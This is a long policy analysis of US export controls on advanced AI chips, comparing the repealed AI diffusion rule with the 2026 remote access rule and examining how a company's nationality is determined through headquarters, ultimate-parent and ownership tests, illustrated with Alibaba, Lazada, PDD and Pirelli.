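BIS built the rule around the risk of diversion, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. If chips are diverted this way, an official who spends as much time on an order from Norway as on one from a country with weak export enforcement is wasting much of that time. CSIS reads the caps as an admission that the United States cannot police every data center. Limiting the number of chips in countries where it has less confidence leaves fewer spare chips that might end up in China.

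Buyers in trusted countries would have faced little of this effort. A buyer in Japan had to sign one declaration and could then order any number of chips. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions by companies worldwide. The rule would also have made buying easier in some middle-tier countries. CSIS notes that parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for every purchase and would have gained the small-order exception.

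For cloud customers, however, most of the convenience came from the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The provider in Frankfurt did not need to ask about a Brazilian customer's parent unless the customer wanted to train a very large model, and hardly any customers do. A rule with the same threshold and no country lists would have spared nearly all customers the same questions. The tiers mattered only for the few customers above the threshold, and even a French customer in that group would have had to show that it had no parent outside the top tier.

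Unlike uniform treatment, tiers also give countries and companies something to work toward. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign company faced the same identity check whether its government prosecuted chip smugglers or ignored them. Under the diffusion rule, a government that gave assurances could double its country's allowance, and a single company that became a national validated operator could have 320,000 H100s by 2027. To qualify, the company had to end its dependence on advanced chips and network equipment from companies in the barred tier and meet detailed security standards, including windowless server rooms and a guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this would lead middle-tier firms to align with the American AI industry and disentangle themselves from China's.

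CSIS explains why the pressure might work. Builders of large data centers borrow heavily and need paying customers soon after opening. An operator waiting for validated status would have to repay its loans with its data center half empty, so it would probably lease the space to an American cloud company that already had approval. A company that BIS had vetted would then control the chips, and the United States would also gain influence over much of the world's computing power.

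This argument is more convincing for companies than for governments, because a company could look up the security standards and how many chips it would get for meeting them. A government could not find out which assurances would be enough, and nothing it did would entitle it to top-tier treatment. CSIS suggested that BIS publish requirements for moving up a tier and create a "Tier 2A", with higher allowances and faster approvals, for countries with large data center projects and better enforcement.

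The text also left it unclear whether a company that met every standard could be approved without its government's involvement. Under one provision, the United States "may" seek assurances from the government before approving a national operator. Under another, an operator from the middle tier was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, so a qualified data center company could still wait years for diplomats to negotiate one.

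### A coarse ranking with complicated exceptions

The middle tier contained most of the world, and CSIS points out that it grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. Every country in it had the same starting allowance, so Malta could license as many chips as India. A cloud provider would learn very little from such a ranking. The provider's instructions for a customer that wanted to train a controlled model were the same whether the customer's parent company was in Switzerland or China.

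BIS tried to correct for this with exceptions, but they made the rule hard to follow. CSIS counts 19 requirements for validated operators. An operator had to report its stock of chips on January 15 and July 15, and submit a fuller account on February 1 and August 1. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic," according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS was then under a new administration and judging its predecessor's rule, but people who supported the rule's aims had similar worries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) endorsed the rule's security objectives and urged policymakers to match any revision to the government's capacity to enforce it.

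Fixing both problems at once would have been difficult. The small-order exception, the government assurances and the national operators all existed to distinguish between buyers that the middle tier grouped together. Without them, the rule would have been much shorter but would have treated Switzerland exactly like Yemen. More tiers would have made the ranking finer, but BIS would have had to justify each new boundary and keep the lists up to date.

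The exemption for published models let a middle-tier developer avoid the control on weights by publishing them, but Chinese companies could then download the model too. BIS accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. CSIS doubts that many developers could have used the exemption, since a cloud provider cannot verify before training that a customer will publish the result, and might refuse the job to be safe. If so, the middle tier would have produced fewer open models, with no increase in closed ones.

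The caps had the least to do with a customer's conduct. If a Polish cloud company with a spotless record applied for 5,000 H100s after other Polish buyers had used up the allowance, BIS would refuse, although it would have approved the same company a month earlier. A universal operator that had reached the 7 percent limit in Poland couldn't add another server there, however well it guarded the building. The Polish company could apply to become a national validated operator, and BIS would then judge it on its own conduct. But it would have to meet the full set of security standards and perhaps wait for the Polish government, even for a fairly modest order.

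BIS also wanted the caps to help the United States keep its technological lead, and the White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home." Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the whole market in advanced AI. Limiting how much computing power leaves the country makes sense for that purpose even if every foreign customer is honest. But it doesn't help a provider identify dishonest customers, so a government that wanted tiers only to decide how closely to check cloud customers could leave the caps out.

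## The case for singling out a few countries of concern

In a single document, BIS repealed the AI diffusion rule and replaced it with the narrower remote access rule. BIS used to rank every country, but it now reserves its heaviest restriction for data centers that rent a lot of computing power to companies from about two dozen listed places, most importantly China. The new rule is still an export control, so it affects cloud customers only through the licenses that chip suppliers and data center operators need.

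BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register three days later. Because it is an interim final rule, it applies while BIS takes comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual consultation beforehand. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of the older "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's term.

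### What is left of the diffusion rule

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights. The worldwide license requirement is also gone, along with the tiers.

BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of its "foreign direct product" rule for advanced computing, which lets the United States control chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, so without the rule, a shipment from Taiwan to Norway could fall outside American control.

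The formal repeal also resolved a legal ambiguity. The diffusion rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for selling the most advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different section of the regulations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided not to enforce the diffusion rule in May 2025, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. A year later, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied.

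### A license that depends on the customer

The remote access rule has two main license requirements: a customer control, which depends on who will use the chips, and a destination control, which depends on where the chips go.

The customer control covers advanced AI chips exported from the United States, sent from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. A company needs a license if it knows that the chips are for a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to entities with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, so a company can't protect itself by declining to ask. BIS will review applications case by case.

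The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the control to data centers "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing therefore counts as a listed customer whether it rents chips in Norway, Kenya or Japan.

The exception seems to be data centers in the United States. BIS says the restrictions apply to "overseas data centers", and a company that buys chips for a data center in Virginia isn't exporting them. A Chinese-owned company could apparently still rent those chips without anyone needing a license under this control.

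Customers can rent chips directly or through a reseller. For example, a Malaysian operator might rent chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to the Jakarta subsidiary of a Hangzhou company. The subsidiary counts as a listed customer because of its Hangzhou parent, but the operator would have to look past the reseller to find this out. BIS expects both data centers and chip exporters to investigate ownership, so the exporter would also need to question the operator before shipping.

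The control can also apply when no chip moves. Suppose a Norwegian operator bought 5,000 chips in 2025 for Norwegian customers and wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore company next spring. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Norway, not an export, and the operator needs a license before it starts. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

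American export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, under the *de minimis* provisions. BIS also denies this exemption here to any company that knows of a prohibited use, so building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't free them from the control.

One exemption lets a data center provide listed companies with any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

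### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million TPP. On the earlier figure of about 15,830 TPP for Nvidia's H100:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,830 TPP per chip ≈ 758 H100s

That is less than half of the 1,700 H100s that almost any company could have bought each year without a license under the diffusion rule. The threshold equals only about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s, which are newer Nvidia chips.

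BIS says it wants to control computing power at a level that can be used to train or run advanced models. The threshold is better suited to controlling the running of models than their training. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the point at which the diffusion rule treats a model as advanced. They could, however, run a finished model for many users or carry out smaller experiments that help a developer prepare a large training run.

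BIS is less clear about whether the limit of 758 H100s applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Its explanation of the license requirement refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate allowance for each customer. Its explanation of changes of use refers to significant volumes supplied to "companies", which suggests a single total for all of them. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular in its summary, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. BIS describes the threshold as "aggregate", but that could simply mean adding up chips.

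The threshold probably applies to the combined access of all listed customers. Morrison Foerster measures access at the data center and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve listed companies from the rest. It also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and how access is added up. Until BIS answers, a cautious operator will count all its listed customers together.

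The difference affects which customers' ownership a provider needs to check. Suppose a provider has 40 Chinese-owned customers that rent 20 H100s each. Each is far below the threshold, but together they use 800 chips. If each customer has its own allowance, the provider only needs to know who owns its largest renters. If there is a single total, it also needs to know who owns its small customers, or it can't tell when it has exceeded the limit.

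BIS also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit. A provider might rent 100 H100s to listed companies at each of ten sites. Each site is far below the threshold on its own, but if the sites are linked, their total exceeds it by more than 30 percent. Large cloud companies link their sites because customers want the reliability, so they are more likely to have their sites counted together than a small operator with several separate buildings.

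### Data centers that already serve listed companies

An operator that was already providing significant computing power to listed companies before November 19 has 90 days to get a license if it wants to continue. Counted from the effective date, this period ends on February 17, 2027. BIS requires the operator to have obtained the license by then, not just applied for it.

Johnson reports that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but BIS gives them to data centers already providing the service. Shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* said on November 18 that the rule had taken effect immediately, but it took effect on November 19.

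An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, since it could lose access to the next generation of chips, but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS's guidance in May was gentler. It told genuine data center operators that they didn't have to stop using or servicing their chips because of it, at least "until further notice". The November rule seems to be that notice for operators that rent to listed companies on a large scale. BIS also makes claims about the legal status of data centers that served such companies in the past. Morrison Foerster considers these claims significant but contestable. An operator may therefore want legal advice before applying for a license, because the application will describe what it has been doing.

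### Five destinations

The destination control requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the customer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

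Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the destination control, so an American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a license but needs one if it knows it will use them to serve listed companies above the threshold.

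| Data center | Customers | License for the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | Norwegian companies | No |
| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | Chinese-owned company using 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the destination |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian companies | No, if the exporter reports |
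| American-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese-owned company using 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |

As the third row shows, the destination control reaches well beyond a short list of hostile customers. A Malaysian hospital group that builds its own data center needs a license even if no Chinese company ever uses it. BIS is using the country to judge where chips might go missing, much as it did in the diffusion rule, but for five countries and with no numerical cap on each.

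BIS also restored older license requirements for chips going to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The list of places where a shipment needs a license is much longer than the fairly short list of countries whose companies count as suspect customers.

BIS now also requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and it gives designers in countries that face a license requirement fewer ways to show otherwise. This stops a company from getting around both controls by designing its own chip and ordering it from a foreign factory.

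### Selling to China and checking who logs in

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some chips to China itself ten months before it restricted renting abroad. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200.

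The applicant must meet many conditions. It must certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

Other conditions concern the people who will use the chips remotely. The Chinese buyer must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users, such as companies on American restriction lists. The application must describe these procedures and the building's physical security, and commit the buyer to limiting the cloud services it offers, including AI training and inference. As mentioned earlier, the exporter must also list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China.

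This comes closer to a customer-identification rule than anything in the remote access rule, but it leaves the work to a data center in China, where American officials are least able to check it. The list of remote users is also awkward for a Chinese cloud company. Nearly all its customers are in China, so it would have to hand over most of its customer list, and it can't list customers who haven't signed up yet. BIS expected the new policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and to take applicants 28.3 hours in all, or about 17 minutes per application, which seems optimistic.

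The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticizes the H200 policy for creating ambiguity and enforcement problems, and for giving China high-end chips it otherwise wouldn't have. Combined with the other rules, the policy also produces odd results. A Chinese company that wants H200s in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review. If it wants to install the same chips in its own data center in Norway, it faces a presumption of denial under the January rule. If it rents them from a Norwegian operator, the operator gets a case-by-case review above the threshold and needs no license below it.

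*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, says the rule aims to align the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. The alignment is incomplete because, for chips more powerful than the H200, BIS presumes it will deny applications to sell to Chinese companies anywhere but will consider applications to rent to them abroad case by case.

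### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins. BIS could then act without waiting for someone to ship a chip or change its use. Its authority could also extend to American data centers, which the remote access rule seems to leave out. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is about foreign access to computers in the United States and expects that implementing it would require more know-your-customer checks.

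Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Act still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. As late as December 4, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among legislation "on the way", along with another bill, MATCH.

A related proposal, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, would let BIS control exports of certain AI systems as well as chips. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that both this and the Remote Access Security Act would probably hinder America's adversaries, but would also limit innovation in the United States. The effect on innovation would depend on how BIS used its powers. A rule that covered only listed companies renting hundreds of chips would affect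 few American developers, while one that required every foreign user to apply for permission would drive away customers who help pay for American data centers.

### Why single out a few countries

If a government bans a company from buying chips but lets it rent the same chips, the ban mainly determines who gets paid for the company's use of them. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips, and TechSpot reports that firms such as Megaspeed built a business on selling this access to Chinese technology companies. BIS calls the customer control a logical extension of the existing license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies. If that requirement is justified, it is hard to explain why large rentals should be exempt.

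The customer control is also more targeted than the diffusion rule, which treated Indian and Chinese cloud customers almost alike. An Indian company now faces no restriction as a customer, while a provider needs a license to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, whether that company is training a model or running one. This is a much better fit if the concern is what Chinese companies and their government might do with advanced AI.

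The customer control also applies whichever foreign country the data center is in, so a Chinese-owned company faces the same license requirement in Malaysia, Norway or Kenya. A rule based on the chips' location, by contrast, gives customers a reason to look for a location without restrictions. To escape the customer control, the company has to conceal or change its ownership, move to an American data center or stay below the threshold. Concealing or changing ownership may be difficult for a large company.

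A short list is also easier for the government to administer. BIS adopted a list that exporters had been using for years, so it didn't have to judge whether Poland's export enforcement was as good as Spain's. It also doesn't have to negotiate assurances or set and track a quota for every country. A government outside the list has no reason to ask why its neighbor ranks higher, at least if its country isn't one of the five destinations.

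How much providers save depends on the threshold. A threshold of 758 H100s is below the frontier scale at which Heim and colleagues thought ownership investigations feasible, but it still excludes the great majority of people who rent a server. If BIS confirms that each customer has its own allowance, a provider could use its billing system to find its largest accounts and investigate only their owners.

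The list could be even shorter. Country Group D:5 includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, whose companies are unlikely to be trying to train advanced models. In the January rule, BIS asked only about remote users from eight places. Using those eight for the customer control would have targeted it more precisely but saved providers little work, because they would still have to look for Chinese owners.

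### Where the customer control may fail

A customer can stay under the threshold by dividing its business among several providers. The threshold applies to one data center or a linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without any operator exceeding it. These chips would be poorly suited to one large training run, in which chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running a finished model, because chips at different operators can serve different users.

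Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, since the customer could spread its rentals across more operators. BIS would need to see one customer's rentals across many operators. With a register of large rentals, similar to the training reports in the 2024 proposal, BIS could see that the same company was behind all ten accounts. But the register would be a heavy burden on foreign operators and would require them to send their customers' names to a foreign government.

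The recommender exemption will be hard to police. Companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run large recommender systems and also develop AI models, and both can use the same chips. A provider might accept a written promise that the chips are only for recommendations, or it might monitor power use and network traffic for signs of other work. Neither method would reliably detect a customer moving a few hundred chips from recommendations to AI development for a month.

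It is also unclear how much investigation is enough. BIS wants "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, but that phrase doesn't set out a procedure. The 2024 proposal was more specific, listing the details to collect and setting a 25 percent test for beneficial owners. An operator in Oslo that rents to a company owned by a Luxembourg fund could reasonably be unsure whether it must identify the fund's investors. It can also be difficult to determine where such a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent.

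Much then depends on BIS, which must decide on license applications from data centers around the world as a February deadline approaches. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the rule, an arrangement that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls unprecedented. McGuire, quoted in TechSpot, infers that Commerce "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained that Commerce was obstructing action on chip exports.

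If McGuire is right, BIS didn't want the customer control it must enforce. Under the case-by-case standard, it could approve most license applications and have little effect, or refuse most of them and produce something close to a ban, without changing the rule. But the officials who bypassed Commerce to write the rule will presumably watch how it handles the licenses.

The record of restricting physical chips isn't encouraging. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Rentals are harder to detect than physical chips because the evidence is in the accounts of a foreign company, which may not want to show them. Stricter limits on renting could also make smuggled chips more valuable. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, support some restrictions on China but warn that badly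 designed ones would damage American interests.

Individuals may fall outside the customer control. BIS wrote it for entities with a headquarters or an ultimate parent, and a person has neither. An engineer in Shanghai who rents chips in her own name might not be covered, though she would be if the provider knew she was renting them for her Chinese employer. Few people could afford to rent 758 H100s for themselves, which would cost more than $36,000 a day at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The greater risk is that a company uses a person as a front, so the provider has to ask where the money comes from.

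The customer control also misses companies that operate in a listed country but are based elsewhere, such as a Canadian business with an office in Shanghai. BIS could extend the control to anyone located in a listed country, which would cover both the engineer and the Canadian business. Providers would then have to judge location largely from login addresses, which are much easier to disguise than a parent company.

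## Which country a multinational company belongs to

A parent company is harder to disguise than a login address, but a provider that identifies the parent may still not know which country to assign the customer to. American rules have relied on the place where a company is registered, its headquarters, the headquarters of its ultimate parent, the size of its owners' stakes and the people who control it. These criteria all place a family firm in Hangzhou in China, but they often place a large multinational in more than one country.

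### Registration and headquarters

The easiest test is the place of incorporation, meaning the country under whose law a company exists. The 2021 order uses it to define American companies, so a Delaware company is a US person whoever owns it. A provider can usually check where a company is incorporated with one certificate or a search of a company register. But a company can incorporate in a country without having an office or employees there. Many large Chinese technology groups incorporate their top company in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, because this makes it easier to raise money from foreign investors.

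The chip rules depend instead on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes, so a company that moves its head office from Shenzhen to Hong Kong still counts as headquartered in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems never to have published a definition of "headquartered". In its May 2026 guidance, BIS confirmed that a company can count as Chinese while located elsewhere, but it didn't say how to decide where a headquarters is or what percentage of ownership makes one company another's ultimate parent.

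BIS's earlier *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) shows the test working in the opposite direction, since operating in China doesn't make a company Chinese. A company located in China but headquartered in the United States or a friendly country wanted a Chinese company to make parts for its chip-making equipment. BIS agreed that the work could go ahead under a temporary license meant for companies from those countries. But the question already stated where the headquarters was, and a cloud provider would need help finding that out.

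A multinational company's country is usually obvious, but not always. For example, the computer maker Lenovo is a Hong Kong company with headquarters in both Beijing and Morrisville, North Carolina. A cautious provider would count it as Chinese because one headquarters is in China, but the guidance doesn't settle the question.

In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about whether a lawsuit belonged in federal court, the Supreme Court defined a company's principal place of business as its "nerve center", where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. An office used only for board meetings doesn't qualify. BIS could adopt this definition in a sentence, which would at least make clear to providers that the address on a company's letterhead isn't enough.

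A provider must also know which countries are on the list on a given day. In the same 2023 answers, BIS explained that Cyprus still appeared in Country Group D:5 although the State Department had suspended the arms embargo on Cyprus for a year. Where the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails. Many holding companies are based in Cyprus, so a provider that relied on the published D:5 list could have wasted a lot of time on them.

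### The ultimate parent

A headquarters test alone would miss most foreign subsidiaries, because a subsidiary can have its own head office. BIS therefore checks the parent separately. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a license exception for certain memory chips. To use it, the company shipping the chips must be headquartered in the United States or a friendly country and must not have an ultimate parent based in Macau or Country Group D:5. A German company run entirely from Munich would fail this test if its ultimate parent were based in Beijing.

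According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the AI diffusion rule's top-tier exception required a buyer to be located in an allied country as well as have its corporate base in one. So a Japanese company's data center in Brazil could not use the exception.

These tests can also give one company two nationalities under a single rule. Suppose a company with headquarters in California and an ultimate parent in Beijing wants chips for a data center in Malaysia. The remote access rule exempts companies from the Malaysian license requirement if either they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in the United States. The company seems to qualify through its own headquarters, but its parent makes it Chinese under the customer control and the 2023 requirement for chip sales, so the exporter would still need a license. The contradiction does no harm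 here because the stricter provision applies, but an exporter who relied only on the exemption would break the law.

Joint ventures are harder to assign to a country. If a Chinese company and a German company each own half of a business in Frankfurt, neither has a majority, so the business could count as having two ultimate parents or none. If it has none, its own headquarters would make it German. BIS could settle this by treating any company with a Chinese owner of 50 percent or more as Chinese, much as the Treasury Department applies sanctions to companies that are at least 50 percent owned by sanctioned people.

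### People who own a quarter, or who are in charge

In its 2024 customer-identification proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted providers to identify the individuals who own at least 25 percent of a company or have substantial control over it. The proposal doesn't try to assign the company a single nationality.

"Substantial control" is meant to cover people who run a company without owning much of it. The wording resembles that of the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law on shell companies. Under the Treasury Department's rules for that law, senior officers have substantial control, as do people who can appoint or remove them and people who direct important decisions. If Commerce took the same approach, nearly every company would have at least one beneficial owner, because nearly every company has a chief executive.

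That would make many customers foreign. The proposal exempts an account only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. An American company whose Canadian chief executive lives in Toronto would apparently be subject to the checks even if Americans owned every share.

The 2021 order treats an individual as a US person if they are a citizen or permanent resident of the United States, or if they are in the country. Everyone else is foreign, so a provider doesn't have to decide whether a Chinese citizen living in Singapore is Chinese or Singaporean.

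A rule based on a country list has to define which country a person or company belongs to. The Justice Department did this in its 2025 rule on the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to countries of concern. The rule goes by residence rather than citizenship, so it restricts a foreigner who lives mainly in China but generally not a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore, unless that person works for a Chinese company or the Chinese government. It also covers companies that exist under Chinese law, have their principal place of business in China, or are at least half owned by parties the rule already covers. These definitions are much more complete than anything in the chip rules, and BIS could borrow most of them.

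### Owners on a blacklist

Who owns a company can also matter, whatever the country. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, concerns companies owned by parties on the Entity List and two other American restriction lists.

Until then, BIS had restricted a listed company and its branches, but not its subsidiaries unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new company and order through it, and BIS would have to find the new company and publish another rule. Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company automatically faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if their direct and indirect stakes add up to at least 50 percent. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

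A smaller stake doesn't trigger the restrictions, but BIS treats a significant minority stake, or shared board members, as a red flag that calls for further investigation. An exporter that can't work out the percentage must resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception that applies. Liability is strict, so an exporter can violate the rule without knowing who the owners are.

The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, but BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, after the United States and China agreed on a trade truce. On the day the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS plans to consider the public comments in later rules, so it may still change the 50 percent test.

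The suspension makes little difference to AI chips bound for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because the ultimate-parent test already applies to those subsidiaries. It leaves a gap for subsidiaries of companies based elsewhere. For example, if BIS lists a Singapore company for smuggling chips, the company's wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia isn't automatically subject to its parent's restrictions while the suspension lasts, and the headquarters test doesn't treat the subsidiary as Chinese. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) names one company this might affect, the Singapore-based Megaspeed, whose ownership is in dispute.

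### Adding up the shares

Percentages are less precise than they look, because there are two common ways to follow them through a chain of companies. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 percent of a Malaysian one. Under the majority method, whoever has a majority at each step controls the next company. The Chinese company controls the Singapore company, which controls the Malaysian one, so the Malaysian company belongs to the Chinese group. The other method multiplies the stakes:

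0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The Chinese company is entitled to only 36 percent of the Malaysian company's profits, although it can probably choose the whole board.

| What the Chinese company owns | Majority method | Multiplied stake |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, which owns 60% of B | B is Chinese | 36% |
| 60% of A, which owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of C | C is Chinese | 21.6% |
| 40% of A, which owns all of B | B is not Chinese | 40% |
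| 60% of A, which owns 30% of B, and another 25% of B directly | B is Chinese (30% + 25% = 55%) | 43% (18% + 25%) |

The majority method suits export controls better than multiplication because it identifies who can decide what the chips do, while multiplication measures who gets the profits. A company with 51 percent at each of four steps can control the company at the bottom, though its multiplied stake is under 7 percent. A 10 percent threshold on the multiplied stake would miss this chain, and a long enough chain would fall below any threshold.

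The Treasury Department uses the majority method for its sanctions. If a person under sanctions owns half of one company, and that company owns half of another, both companies are subject to the sanctions. BIS designed the Affiliates Rule to be consistent with this practice. If the rule were in force and the Chinese company in the example were on the Entity List, the rule would therefore apply to the Malaysian company.

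The majority method has a weakness too, as the 40 percent row shows. If thousands of small investors who rarely vote own the other 60 percent of A, the Chinese company may control A in practice. A provider can find this out only by looking at how the shareholders vote and who appoints the directors, which is why the 2024 proposal included substantial control.

Splitting the ownership defeats a 25 percent test more simply. If five people in Shanghai each own 20 percent of a company in Singapore, none of them owns enough shares to count as a beneficial owner that way, although together they own the whole company. The provider would have to identify whoever runs the company, who might be a hired manager from Australia. The ultimate-parent test doesn't help, because the company has no parent and its headquarters is in Singapore.

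The Affiliates Rule deals with this by adding stakes together. If three of five equal owners were companies on the Entity List, their combined 60 percent would bring the company under the rule. If only two were, their 40 percent would be a red flag. A rule about countries could add up the stakes of all owners from one country in the same way, but the total would not always indicate control. Five founding partners may well act together, but a thousand unconnected investors who happen to live in China don't control the company.

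### Four companies

Four well-known companies show how widely the results of these tests can differ. Alibaba is a Chinese internet and cloud group, and Lazada, an online retailer, is its subsidiary in Singapore. PDD, the owner of the shopping app Temu, moved its principal executive offices from Shanghai to Dublin in 2023. Pirelli is an Italian tire maker whose largest shareholder is Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned group. The ownership figures are for early 2025.

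| Test | Alibaba | Lazada | PDD | Pirelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Cayman Islands | Singapore | Cayman Islands | Italy |
| Headquarters | China | Singapore | Ireland, formally | Italy |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | China (no parent above it) | China | Ireland, formally (no parent above it) | Italy, or China if Sinochem is its parent |
| Owner of 25 percent or more | None | Alibaba | The founder, with about 25 percent | Sinochem, with 37 percent |
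| Owner of 50 percent or more | None | Alibaba | None | None |
| Control | Partnership of senior managers | Alibaba | No majority holder | In dispute |
| Chinese under the remote access rule? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

Alibaba is commonly considered Chinese and has its headquarters in China, but an ownership test that ignored headquarters might not classify it as Chinese. Investors around the world own its shares, while its managers keep control through the Alibaba Partnership, which can nominate most of the board. Its leaders' citizenship is also a poor guide, since Joseph Tsai, who became chairman in 2023, is a Canadian citizen born in Taiwan.

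Lazada is an example of why the ultimate-parent test is needed. A provider that checked only Lazada's registration and head office would find Singapore for both. Alibaba's majority stake in Lazada is public knowledge, so in this case the provider needs to look only one level up the ownership chain.

PDD is the most difficult case. It has no parent company, so its nationality depends on where it is headquartered. If a formal address in Dublin is enough, PDD is Irish, and a data center could rent it any number of chips without a license. Under the Supreme Court's definition, a provider would have to find out where PDD's top executives actually work. Much of PDD's business and most of its staff are still in China. BIS has not defined "headquartered", which matters more for a company like PDD than for ordinary subsidiaries.

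The stake held by PDD's founder, Colin Huang, also shows how arbitrary a fixed percentage can be. It is so close to 25 percent that the company could push it below that threshold by issuing shares to employees, or above it by buying back shares from other investors. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider might therefore have to identify him as an owner one year but not the next, though his influence would hardly have changed.

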